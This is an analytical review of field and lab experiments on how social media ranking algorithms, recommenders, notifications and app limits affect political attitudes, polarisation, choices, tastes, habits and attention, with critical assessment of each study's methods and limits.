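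The researchers found some direct evidence for this in the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations), but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. If these people went back to their chronological feeds, about 24% of the posts would come from conservative accounts, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on the minority of participants who ran the extension at the end. People who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in the kinds of account they followed.

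This could account for the null result that Guess and colleagues found on Facebook and Instagram. By 2020, users had had years to follow accounts that the algorithm had shown them. A chronological feed of those accounts is still partly shaped by the algorithm, so it is a poor approximation of having no algorithm. Experiments in which people leave Facebook fit this explanation, because leaving also removes the followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation and one from 2020 that reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the 2020 effect missed the significance threshold that its researchers had set in advance.

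But there are several reasons for doubt:

- Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Press summaries report that its effects persist after people return to the chronological feed, but this is an inference from a different group, who had already been using the algorithm when the study began.
- Opinions may last without any help from followed accounts. If a feed persuades someone that an investigation is unfair, they won't necessarily change their mind when the posts stop. An experiment that asked people to unfollow the new accounts as well as switching back could separate these explanations.
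- People who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. They were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.
- The mechanism doesn't explain all of the Meta results. Nyhan and colleagues directly reduced what people saw from like-minded sources, which presumably included many that they had chosen to follow, and attitudes still didn't change.

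I find it plausible that followed accounts explain part of the difference, but the platforms may also have had different effects. X's algorithm showed more conservative content to both Democrats and Republicans, which makes a shift in the average easy to detect. An algorithm that gave each side more of its own content might not change the average.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of post. A browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and used a language model to score every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition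 to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

The study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Participants used their normal feeds for three days, then the extension changed some of their feeds for a week. In one experiment (727 people), it moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the treated group's exposure to them by 91%. In the other (529 people), it added about 11 flagged posts a day from the participant's own political side, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

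Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were similar for both parties. Most participants hadn't noticed any change in their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

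The estimates are rough, with confidence intervals running from almost zero to more than four degrees. Oddly, adding a few hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. This may be chance, or the posts the extension added may have affected people more than the typical post it removed. Short surveys inside the feed found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

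Piccardi and colleagues show how hostile posts affect people, but not how many of those posts appear in the feed because of X's ranking. Audits of X's feed by Milli and colleagues and by Epstein and colleagues address that question more directly. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this is typical, ranking by engagement would promote hostile posts mainly because they are political.

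### Five other ways to rank a feed

Removing hostility is only one possible change. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X, three of them chosen through a competition:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
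- One replaced political posts with others that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, on topics that matched the user's interests.

The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election, from September to February. It included 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept their normal feeds. With all five rankers pooled, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards the other side and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The ranker that added news and the one that moved outrage down the feed had the largest effects, at about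 0.04 standard deviations each, but the study couldn't establish that they were better than the other three.

Affective polarisation in America has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, so Stray and colleagues conclude that the rankers' 1.5-degree reduction reversed around two and a half years of it. This makes a small effect sound large. It is more useful to compare the reduction with those from other attempts to reduce polarisation, which average 5.4 degrees. Those attempts are mostly one-off exercises whose effects wear off, whereas a platform can leave a new ranking in place indefinitely.

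The polarisation result also needs some caution because the study tested ten main outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely. All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which is reassuring, although they shared a control group. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

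*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary of the project, argues that a platform could achieve more than the experiment did. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. If everyone had the new ranking, users who became less polarised would share less polarising material, and creators would have a reason to make more constructive posts. These effects are plausible, but the experiment couldn't measure them, and creators might learn to game the new scores.

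The rankers reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. If X's ranking already maximised time on the site, changing it shouldn't have increased that time. Perhaps X's ranking is bad at maximising time, or perhaps it is designed to maximise something else, since its published weights mostly reward actions such as replies and shares. Although the rankers reduced hostility between parties, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the rankers that added news and challenged stereotypes.

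### What people believe about everyone else

A feed might change a person's impression of other people's views without changing their own. Brady and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* by building their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders do so. They did this partly because the researchers in the Meta study hadn't controlled the algorithms, so it was unclear which features had caused the differences in content.

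They enrolled 2,000 American users for eight weeks around the 2024 election and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement. The second was chronological but, unlike the chronological feeds in the other experiments, drew on posts from across Bluesky and not just from accounts the user followed. The third, called "diversified extremity", started from engaging posts but moved down toxic ones and those by extremely prolific accounts. Of the 2,000 users, 1,475 took part long enough to count as completing the study.

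According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed had roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Much of the toxic material came from outside people's networks, where 15.8% of posts were toxic at the peak, compared with 10% of posts from inside.

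People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. Other effects were not what Brady and colleagues had predicted. The engagement group rated toxic political posts about five points less acceptable to others, on a 100-point scale, than the chronological group did, whereas the researchers had expected that seeing more of these posts would make them seem more acceptable. Before the election, the engagement group also gave lower estimates of the amount of toxic content on Bluesky, although their own feeds had more of it. So people don't simply assume that the whole platform resembles their feed.

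The feeds had no detectable effect on the extremity of people's views about six issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The estimated differences were generally less than one point out of 100. There was also no clear change in what people posted, liked or shared, but this result is much less informative because people so rarely engaged with the kinds of content in question. Brady and colleagues acknowledge in their replies to referees that the data exclude only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50–70% or a rise of more than 100–175%. The number of logins didn't change either, but the study required people to log in twice a day.

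Before the study began, one referee warned that it was too small to detect effects on attitudes of the size typical in this field, and the researchers shifted their focus from people's own animosity to their perceptions of others' animosity. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the network grew greatly during the study. Applying the 80% figure to other platforms would be a mistake.

### Where the results agree and clash

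| Platform and period | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political views | Effect on feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | During the election campaign | None detected | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected | None detected |
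| X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | Not a main outcome | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Engagement-based instead of chronological | 8 weeks | No change in extremity detected | Own network seemed more hostile to the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankers | 6 months | Not a main outcome | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

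The kind of content seems to explain this pattern better than the length of an experiment does. Length doesn't explain much, since a week was enough for hostile posts to have an effect. Like-minded content may be fairly harmless compared with hostile content. Nyhan and colleagues found that seeing less from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on attitudes. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that short-term exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations in YouTube experiments had limited effects on polarisation, although Stray and colleagues class these experiments with lab studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. The experiments that did change feelings between the parties altered how much hostile, constructive or credible material people saw.

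The two experiments on X are harder to reconcile. Hostile posts made people colder towards the other party, but switching on X's whole algorithm didn't. One possibility is that chronological feeds also contain many hostile posts, so switching feeds changes people's exposure far less than removing 91% of hostile posts does. Another is that the effect was too small to detect. Calculated from the published p-value, the uncertainty in Gauthier and colleagues' combined estimate for party loyalty and affective polarisation is about 0.035 standard deviations either way, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one in the six-month experiment.

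Views on current events appear to be easier to change than longer-standing commitments. On X, opinions shifted on policy priorities, ongoing investigations and a foreign war, but party loyalty did not change. On Bluesky, eight weeks of extra outrage in the feed did not change views on abortion or gun control. This is plausible, because people have had years to make up their minds about abortion but may have had only weeks to form a view of a new indictment.

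The evidence that ranking captures attention is more consistent. People used Facebook and Instagram much less without the algorithm, and switching on X's algorithm raised an index of engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations. Hostile posts don't seem essential for holding attention, since Piccardi and colleagues removed most of them without a detectable drop in use. However, Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which toxic content increased engagement, so platforms may still have some incentive to show it.

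None of these experiments shows that a change in opinion outlasts the feed that caused it. Participants in the 2023 study of X were still on their assigned feeds when they answered the final survey, and the last measurements in the six-month experiment came while the new rankers were running. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the feeds went back to normal, which is the closest any of the experiments came to testing whether effects persist.

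## Experiments on whether recommendations change tastes or only choices

Experiments on films, songs and short videos come closer than the political experiments to testing whether recommendations change what people like, but nearly all of them measure what people choose. Suppose a streaming service puts a Korean thriller at the top of someone's screen and they watch it. They may not have known the film existed. They may have expected it to be dull, but taken the recommendation as a sign that they would enjoy it. Or months of similar recommendations may have given them a taste for Korean thrillers. Only the last is a preference shift, but the viewing log looks the same in all three cases.

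### Changing what people see

Netflix's recommender drives about 80% of viewing on the service, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). That figure doesn't show what people would have watched without the recommender, so experiments are more informative. In one experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers, a set of improvements to the recommender shifted recommendations towards moderately popular titles that suited people better, and engagement rose. The simplest explanation is that people found more of what they already liked.

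*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment that gave more prominence to whole categories, such as films rather than series, for eight groups of about a million users each. The five-week experiment was meant to check a model of how recommendations affect choices. A similar design could test for changed tastes by tracking whether each group kept choosing its category after the extra prominence ended.

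### Seeing a film and learning about it

The best evidence on why recommendations change choices comes from MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each user, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted the user would like most. They sorted these into groups of three with nearly equal predicted ratings, then randomly assigned one film from each group to each of three sets. This let them compare a person's recommended films with other films that suited the same person equally well. They followed 1,006 users for about six months.

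| Set of films | Where the user could come across them in the experiment | Share watched |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nowhere | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | A survey showing the title and poster | 1.4% |
| Recommended | The site's "top picks", with a predicted rating, and sometimes the survey | 3.2% |

The survey asked users what rating they would expect to give each film and how sure they were, so they considered the film without being told that the site recommended it. Considering a film in this way raised the chance of watching it by 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation raised it by a further 1.8. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work mainly by giving people information. In the latest version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues add that this information matters most for less experienced consumers.

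The split between exposure and information is less certain. The table uses a strict measure of whether someone had watched a film during the study. With a looser measure, which counts any film the user rated, exposure adds 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3. The strict measure is probably better, since a survey can prompt people to rate films they saw years ago. But the recommended films appeared on the home page, where users could click through to a trailer and synopsis, so some of the 1.8 points may reflect prominence and convenience.

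The survey answers only partly support the informational account. On average, a recommendation didn't make people more certain about a film or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It did both for people who had been very unsure, but the changes were small. For the most uncertain users, the expected rating moved about 0.055 points closer to the prediction on a scale up to five. Based on how beliefs and viewing were related in the same data, changes of this size would raise the chance of watching by only about 0.1 percentage points. The true effect on beliefs is probably larger, because people convinced by a recommendation would often have watched the film, which excluded them from this comparison.

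None of these results requires anyone's taste to change. Someone who watches *John Wick* becomes surer about whether they would enjoy *The Equalizer*, which makes them more likely to watch it. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching a film affects beliefs about similar films in this way, though a recommendation alone did not. One recommendation could therefore lead to a month of action films without changing the person's underlying taste.

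### Ratings that influence ratings

If recommendations change how much people enjoy things, telling people they will like something should make them like it more. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested this in laboratory experiments (*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, 2013). When they showed people artificially high or low predicted ratings for television shows and jokes, people's own ratings moved towards those predictions. In later experiments with songs, randomly assigned recommendations also affected how much people were willing to pay.

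These results are weaker evidence of changed tastes than they seem, because the predicted rating had the same effect whether people saw it before or after watching a television show. A rating shown afterward can't have changed how much someone enjoyed watching the show, so it probably affected how they translated their enjoyment into a score. The effect on willingness to pay is harder to explain by how people use rating scales, but someone who isn't sure what a song is worth to them could reasonably treat a high rating as information.

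Ratings can also lead people to choose things that don't suit them. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, ran an online market in which participants earned more by choosing products that matched their type. When everyone had the same tastes, displaying average ratings raised earnings. When tastes differed, ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted earnings towards whichever type the early ratings favoured.

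### The sleep reminders that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang, reports a field experiment that tracked people's feeds long enough to see how the recommender used their responses. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms worked with 28 celebrities to produce clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so it added at most one clip to a feed of roughly 400 videos a day.

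The experiment compared 100,000 treated users with a control group of 100,000. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group and total use was 2.18% higher. The effect on total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. These figures average over the whole treated group, but only 18.5% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the entire effect came from people who received a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign.

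Luo and colleagues explain this in four steps:

1. The recommender underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any.
2. The campaign put a celebrity video in these users' feeds anyway.
3. Their responses gave the recommender new data about what they would watch.
4. The recommender changed what it showed them and kept doing so after the boost ended.

In their model, a user has a fixed taste θ for celebrity videos, and the platform has an estimate m of that taste. New data change the estimate to

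$$m' = (1-\omega)\,m + \omega\,\theta$$

where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Changing the feed is costly, so the platform does it only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Suppose θ = 0.6, m = 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. If ordinary use gives ω = 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.24 and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.4 and the user starts to get more celebrity videos.

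Some of the data fit this account well. Categories that tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos before the experiment, such as games and anime, took up more of the feed, while books, cars and news took up less. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which was outside the recommender the platform had altered.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The share of celebrity entertainment in the average treated user's feed rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06%, which seems too small a change to keep users awake. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category, since users became more likely to watch the videos it showed them in almost every category. They also expected the feed to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but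 the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

The reminders may have worked as intended for users who hadn't been on the app late at night in the week before the campaign. Among these users, late-night use fell slightly in the treated group, although this could easily be chance.

### Discovering a taste or creating one

Luo and colleagues take the results to show that the platform discovered a preference its users already had. Their model can't represent a change in taste, because it holds preferences (θ) fixed. If the campaign or the weeks of altered recommendations afterwards had given users a new taste for celebrity videos, they would still have responded to the new videos, and the recommender would still have shown them more.

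Luo and colleagues do consider some explanations in which users themselves changed. They argue that the effect of a persuasive message would fade once the campaign ended, whereas this one lasted for weeks. But habits can last for weeks too, and the effect on late-night use halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign. They also argue that a habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, which doesn't fit a change across 38 categories of video. I don't find this decisive, because someone who gets used to staying up may want different videos at 2 a.m. than at dinner time, and the platform's recommender takes the time of day into account. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a subtler effect, in which the celebrity clips strengthened people's connection to the platform as a whole.

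The data support the idea that the recommender learned something, but can't show whether it learned about an old taste or a new one. The platform could have helped answer this by excluding the responses of a random half of the treated users from its training data. If late-night use had stayed high among those users, the change would have been in the users themselves. If it had fallen back at once, the lasting effect must have depended on the altered feed.

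Even if users already had the preference, they may not endorse it. The recommender inferred it from what people watched in the early hours of the morning, which, in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, could reflect how moreish the videos were. The experiment included no surveys or well-being measures that could show whether users were glad they had stayed up.

Asking people about their tastes wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people also have to discover what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer with fixed tastes who learns about them only through experience. Someone who has only seen boxing clips with excitable commentary can't tell whether they like the boxing or the commentary, so their opinion of boxing may change sharply when they see a fight with quieter commentary. The model produces shifting or inconsistent evaluations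 like these without any change in taste, though psychologists often take them as a sign that people construct their preferences on the spot.

### Users who train the algorithm

Users can also change their behaviour to influence what they'll see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a simple music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people in two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would learn mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it would learn mainly from how long they listened. The songs were random in both cases. Participants in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second.

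The researchers also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.8 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm more. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band, explaining, "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm".

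Telling people which button matters probably encourages them to press it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. About 20% of participants clearly described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use, 42% said they didn't, and the other answers were ambiguous. Some participants reported using private browsing, or separate accounts for different purposes.

Any study that infers tastes from clicks can mistake a change in how people steer an algorithm for a change in their tastes. If a platform changes its algorithm and users start pressing "like" on different songs, their tastes may be the same as before, and they may be using their likes differently to get the recommendations they want. Being able to steer the algorithm also gives users some control over their feeds.

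Letting users choose between algorithms might be a more direct way to give them power. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell which algorithm serves them better. The experiment used lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 or $10 instead of products, so Schleef could measure each person's attitude to risk and work out which lotteries they should prefer. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other also favored lotteries with low expected payouts, much as a shop might promote its highest-margin products.

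The 284 participants made ten choices with each algorithm. With the second, they picked lotteries worth $0.57 less to them on average, judging by the risk attitudes they had revealed beforehand. They picked the top-ranked lottery less often (21% of the time, against 45% with the first), but this only partly protected them. Because Schleef measured their preferences in advance and held them fixed in the analysis, this is a clear case of steering that doesn't depend on a change in taste.

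Participants could then spend up to $1 to improve their chances of getting the algorithm they preferred for ten more rounds. On average, they paid $0.14 towards the better one. The amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it, and Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

This conclusion goes a bit beyond the evidence. Spending the full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, so it was worthwhile only if that algorithm was worth at least $2 more than the other, which it never was. Even someone who understood the algorithms perfectly would have paid nothing, however much they had gained. People might do better with a free choice, a description of what each algorithm is for, and more than ten rounds of experience.

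### What a test of preference change would need

In a convincing experiment, researchers would measure people's tastes before changing their recommendations. They would ask people how much they like certain kinds of item and what they know about them, so that they could separate new tastes from new information. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a method for collecting people's expectations about items they haven't tried. The method is designed to work on any platform with a recommender.

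The experiment would then vary what people see for months, since a taste that takes a year to develop won't show up in a five-week test. Afterwards, the researchers would measure tastes again outside the recommender's influence, with the same options for everyone. People should know that their answers won't affect any future feed, or they may answer strategically. Measuring tastes again several months later would show whether any difference lasts.

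The hardest part would be telling whether a recommender created a taste or helped people discover one. Suppose a recommender has spent months showing one group a lot of boxing and a control group none, and the first group now likes boxing more. Researchers could then show the control group a varied sample of good boxing clips, enough to find out whether they enjoy it. If they soon like boxing as much as the first group does, the recommender probably helped people discover a taste they would have had anyway. If a gap remains after a fair trial, that would be much better evidence that the recommendations had changed what people like.

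## Experiments on notifications, time limits and self-control

Some experiments change how easily people can reach their feeds, or how often their phones interrupt them, without changing what the feeds contain. These experiments can test whether people spend more time on their phones than they planned to, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model of an impulsive and a reflective self. They can't test whether a feed changes anyone's tastes.

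### Paying people to use less, and letting them limit themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most informative of these experiments, which ran in the spring and summer of 2020. About 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent 153 minutes a day.

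Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a combination of self-control problems and habit formation, in which using something now increases demand for it later. They designed a separate treatment to detect each.

To detect habit formation, researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group (39%). That reduction shows only that people respond to money, so the test of habit was how much they used the apps after the payments stopped. They used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If past use had no effect on present demand, their use should have returned to normal immediately.

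To detect self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Someone who already sticks to their plans has no use for such a tool. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people could "snooze" a limit when they reached it, but they usually had to wait first. Participants weren't paid to use the tool, but 78% still had limits in the final weeks that were tight enough to restrict their use. Use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks, and people were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks.

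About 12 of those 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, so total phone use fell by only about 10 minutes. The experiment shows that people use these apps more than they planned to, but it didn't alter any design feature, so it can't show how much autoplay or ranking contributes. Participants also reported exercising and saving too little, so some of the problem would probably exist however the apps were designed.

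### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the effect of the limit tool, because their model adds the habits that overuse creates. In the model, past use builds up a "habit stock" $s$, which raises later use $x$:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t), \qquad x_t = \lambda s_t + \text{other terms}$$

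Each period lasts three weeks. The number ρ determines how much of the habit survives into the next period, and λ is the extra use that each unit of habit produces. The other terms cover temptation, price and how much the person values the apps. The way the bonus effect faded, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, implies that ρ is about 0.30 and λ about 1.15. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

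1. In its first three weeks, the limit tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model treats this as the direct effect of temptation.
2. If someone permanently uses the apps for one more minute a day, their habit stock eventually rises by ρ/(1−ρ), or about 0.43. This adds 1.15 × 0.43 ≈ 0.49 minutes of use.
3. Those 0.49 minutes strengthen the habit further and add another 0.24 minutes, and so on. Altogether, one minute becomes 1/(1−0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes.
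4. Temptation therefore accounts for 24.3 × 1.96 ≈ 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

Nobody in the experiment actually reduced their use by 48 minutes because of the limits. The figure depends on several assumptions:

- The limit tool removes temptation completely. It probably didn't, since people snoozed their limits, and this would make the estimate too low. If the tool removed only half of the temptation, the same calculation would give about 95 minutes.
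- Habits fade in the same way whether people cut down because of a payment or a limit. The data give some reason to doubt this. According to the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as people lost the habit, but it shrank slightly. Without the habit multiplier, the estimate would be about 24 minutes, or 16% of use.
- People ignore habit formation when they decide how much to use an app. Participants knew about the bonus three weeks in advance and correctly predicted that its effects would last, but they barely cut down beforehand. Relaxing this assumption makes little difference.
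- Demand responds to price in a straight line, and habits decay at a constant rate.
- One person's use doesn't affect anyone else's. If people draw their friends in, self-control problems would cause more use than the model implies.

Most of the researchers' 19 alternative estimates are higher than 31%, but they come from variations on the same model, so they can't be used to test whether that model describes habit correctly. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the tool would probably have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

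Participants also vary widely around the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems add more than 100 minutes of use a day for 13% of participants and less than 10 minutes for roughly a quarter. In a policy brief on the same experiment, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have changed a lot since 2020, particularly with the spread of short videos.

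People can use an app too much and still benefit from it. The brief estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, but cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. It had no detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

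Habit formation is also a kind of preference change, since past use makes people want more. But the experiment varied how long people used the apps, not what they saw, so it isn't evidence that recommendations shift preferences. The effect of the bonus may also have lasted for reasons other than habit, such as people finding other things to do or losing touch with friends online during the three weeks of lighter use.

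### Why short videos may be harder to stop watching

In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2026) models how the length of a video could affect self-control. In the model, temptation makes the next few minutes of watching feel better than they are. Suppose each minute of video is worth −1 to a viewer, who has better things to do, but temptation adds 3 to each of the next two minutes. A one-minute clip then feels worth −1 + 3 = 2, so the person watches it. The same is true of each clip that follows, so they keep watching while always expecting to stop soon. A ten-minute video feels worth −10 + 6 = −4, so they never start it. In this example, the person would keep watching a series of videos if each were shorter than six minutes.

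In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, short items give people more opportunities to leave, which might seem to imply the opposite. The models are compatible if the end of a clip helps people leave only when temptation has time to fade. In Bao's simulations, a compulsory five-minute break whenever viewers pay for more episodes makes the average user 18 cents better off, compared with 5 cents for a one-minute break.

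Bao's data come from 11,512 American viewers of a drama with 80 one-minute episodes. After some free episodes, viewers pay with tokens. A $4.99 token pack covers about eight episodes and a $29.99 pack about 82, so small packs cost far more per episode. Many viewers bought small packs and then watched more episodes than they had first paid for. They seem not to have anticipated how much they would watch.

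But buying a small pack is also a sensible way to find out whether a story is good. Bao calculated whether viewers who bought a small pack at each stage would have saved money, on average, by buying the $9.99 pack instead. Those who bought before episode 40 would have lost money by switching. Those who bought between episodes 40 and 70 would have saved at most $2.62, but each ten-episode stretch had fewer than 100 observations. Bao regards this as a lower bound on overpayment and as strong evidence of self-control problems. The evidence seems weaker than that, because most of the small purchases came early, when caution was reasonable.

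These viewers were also following a story and paying for it, unlike most people watching a free feed of unrelated clips. Bao extrapolates to TikTok and estimates a loss of $10.2 billion a month, but calls the calculation a "fun exercise".

### What notifications do

Laboratory experiments suggest that notifications briefly disrupt concentration. *The hidden cost of a smartphone* (Upshaw, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) found that people responded more slowly in an attention task when they heard a phone notification than when they heard a control sound.

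A newer experiment by Hippolyte Fournier and colleagues measured how long the disruption lasts. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 180 university students did a Stroop task while notifications popped up on the screen. They had to name the colour of a printed word and ignore its meaning, for example by answering "red" when the word "blue" appeared in red ink. One group believed the notifications were their own messages, another saw readable notifications that belonged to someone else, and a third saw only blurred ones. A notification slowed people in all three groups for about seven seconds, so sudden movement on the screen was enough to cause some delay, but the effect was largest for people who thought the messages were theirs.

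The students received more than 100 notifications a day on average. If every one arrived during demanding work, they would think more slowly for about 12 minutes a day. The actual time lost is less than that, because people still get some thinking done while slowed and many notifications arrive when they aren't concentrating.

Field experiments on switching notifications off have had less encouraging results. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 205 people in which the treated group disabled notifications for a week. Phone logs showed no effect on screen time or on how often people checked their phones. The treated group didn't report feeling less distracted or more productive either. They felt that they checked their phones less out of habit, but they were more afraid of missing out.

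In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested different notification schedules with 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks, participants received notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. People who got three batches a day were less stressed, more attentive and in a better mood than those who got notifications as usual. People who got no notifications had few of these benefits and felt more anxious.

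The results on batching are less certain than the null result for screen time. Participants knew how their notifications had changed, and they rated their own mood and attention. They did so on many measures, which makes a chance finding more likely. The analysis also left out 108 people who had answered too few surveys, although similar proportions of each group completed the study.

There are several ways in which a notification could disrupt attention even though switching notifications off doesn't reduce phone use:

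- People may check their phones mostly out of habit. Removing the alerts then leaves the habit in place, and a week may be too short for it to fade.
- An alert can save people from checking. Someone who is expecting a message can ignore a silent phone if they know it will buzz, but has to keep looking if it won't. This would also explain why batches at fixed times seem to work better than silence.
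- The two kinds of study measure different things. A delay of a few seconds in a colour-naming task could be real and still be too small to affect a day's screen time or a person's impression of how distracted they were.

These experiments are also a poor test of platforms' own tactics. Fitz and colleagues, for example, didn't distinguish between friends' messages and the alerts that platforms send to bring people back. Removing only those alerts might reduce use without making people worry about missing a message.

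### Two weeks without mobile internet

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tried a much stronger intervention. Participants agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with a computer. One group started at once, and the other served as the control group for two weeks before starting.

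Average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day in the group that started at once, and from 336 to 322 in the waiting group. After the block ended, the first group's average rose to 265 minutes. Well-being, mental health and sustained attention improved. Castelo and colleagues measured attention with a computer task and self-reports, and they liken the gain on the task to reversing about ten years of age-related decline. People also reported spending more time socialising in person, exercising and being in nature.

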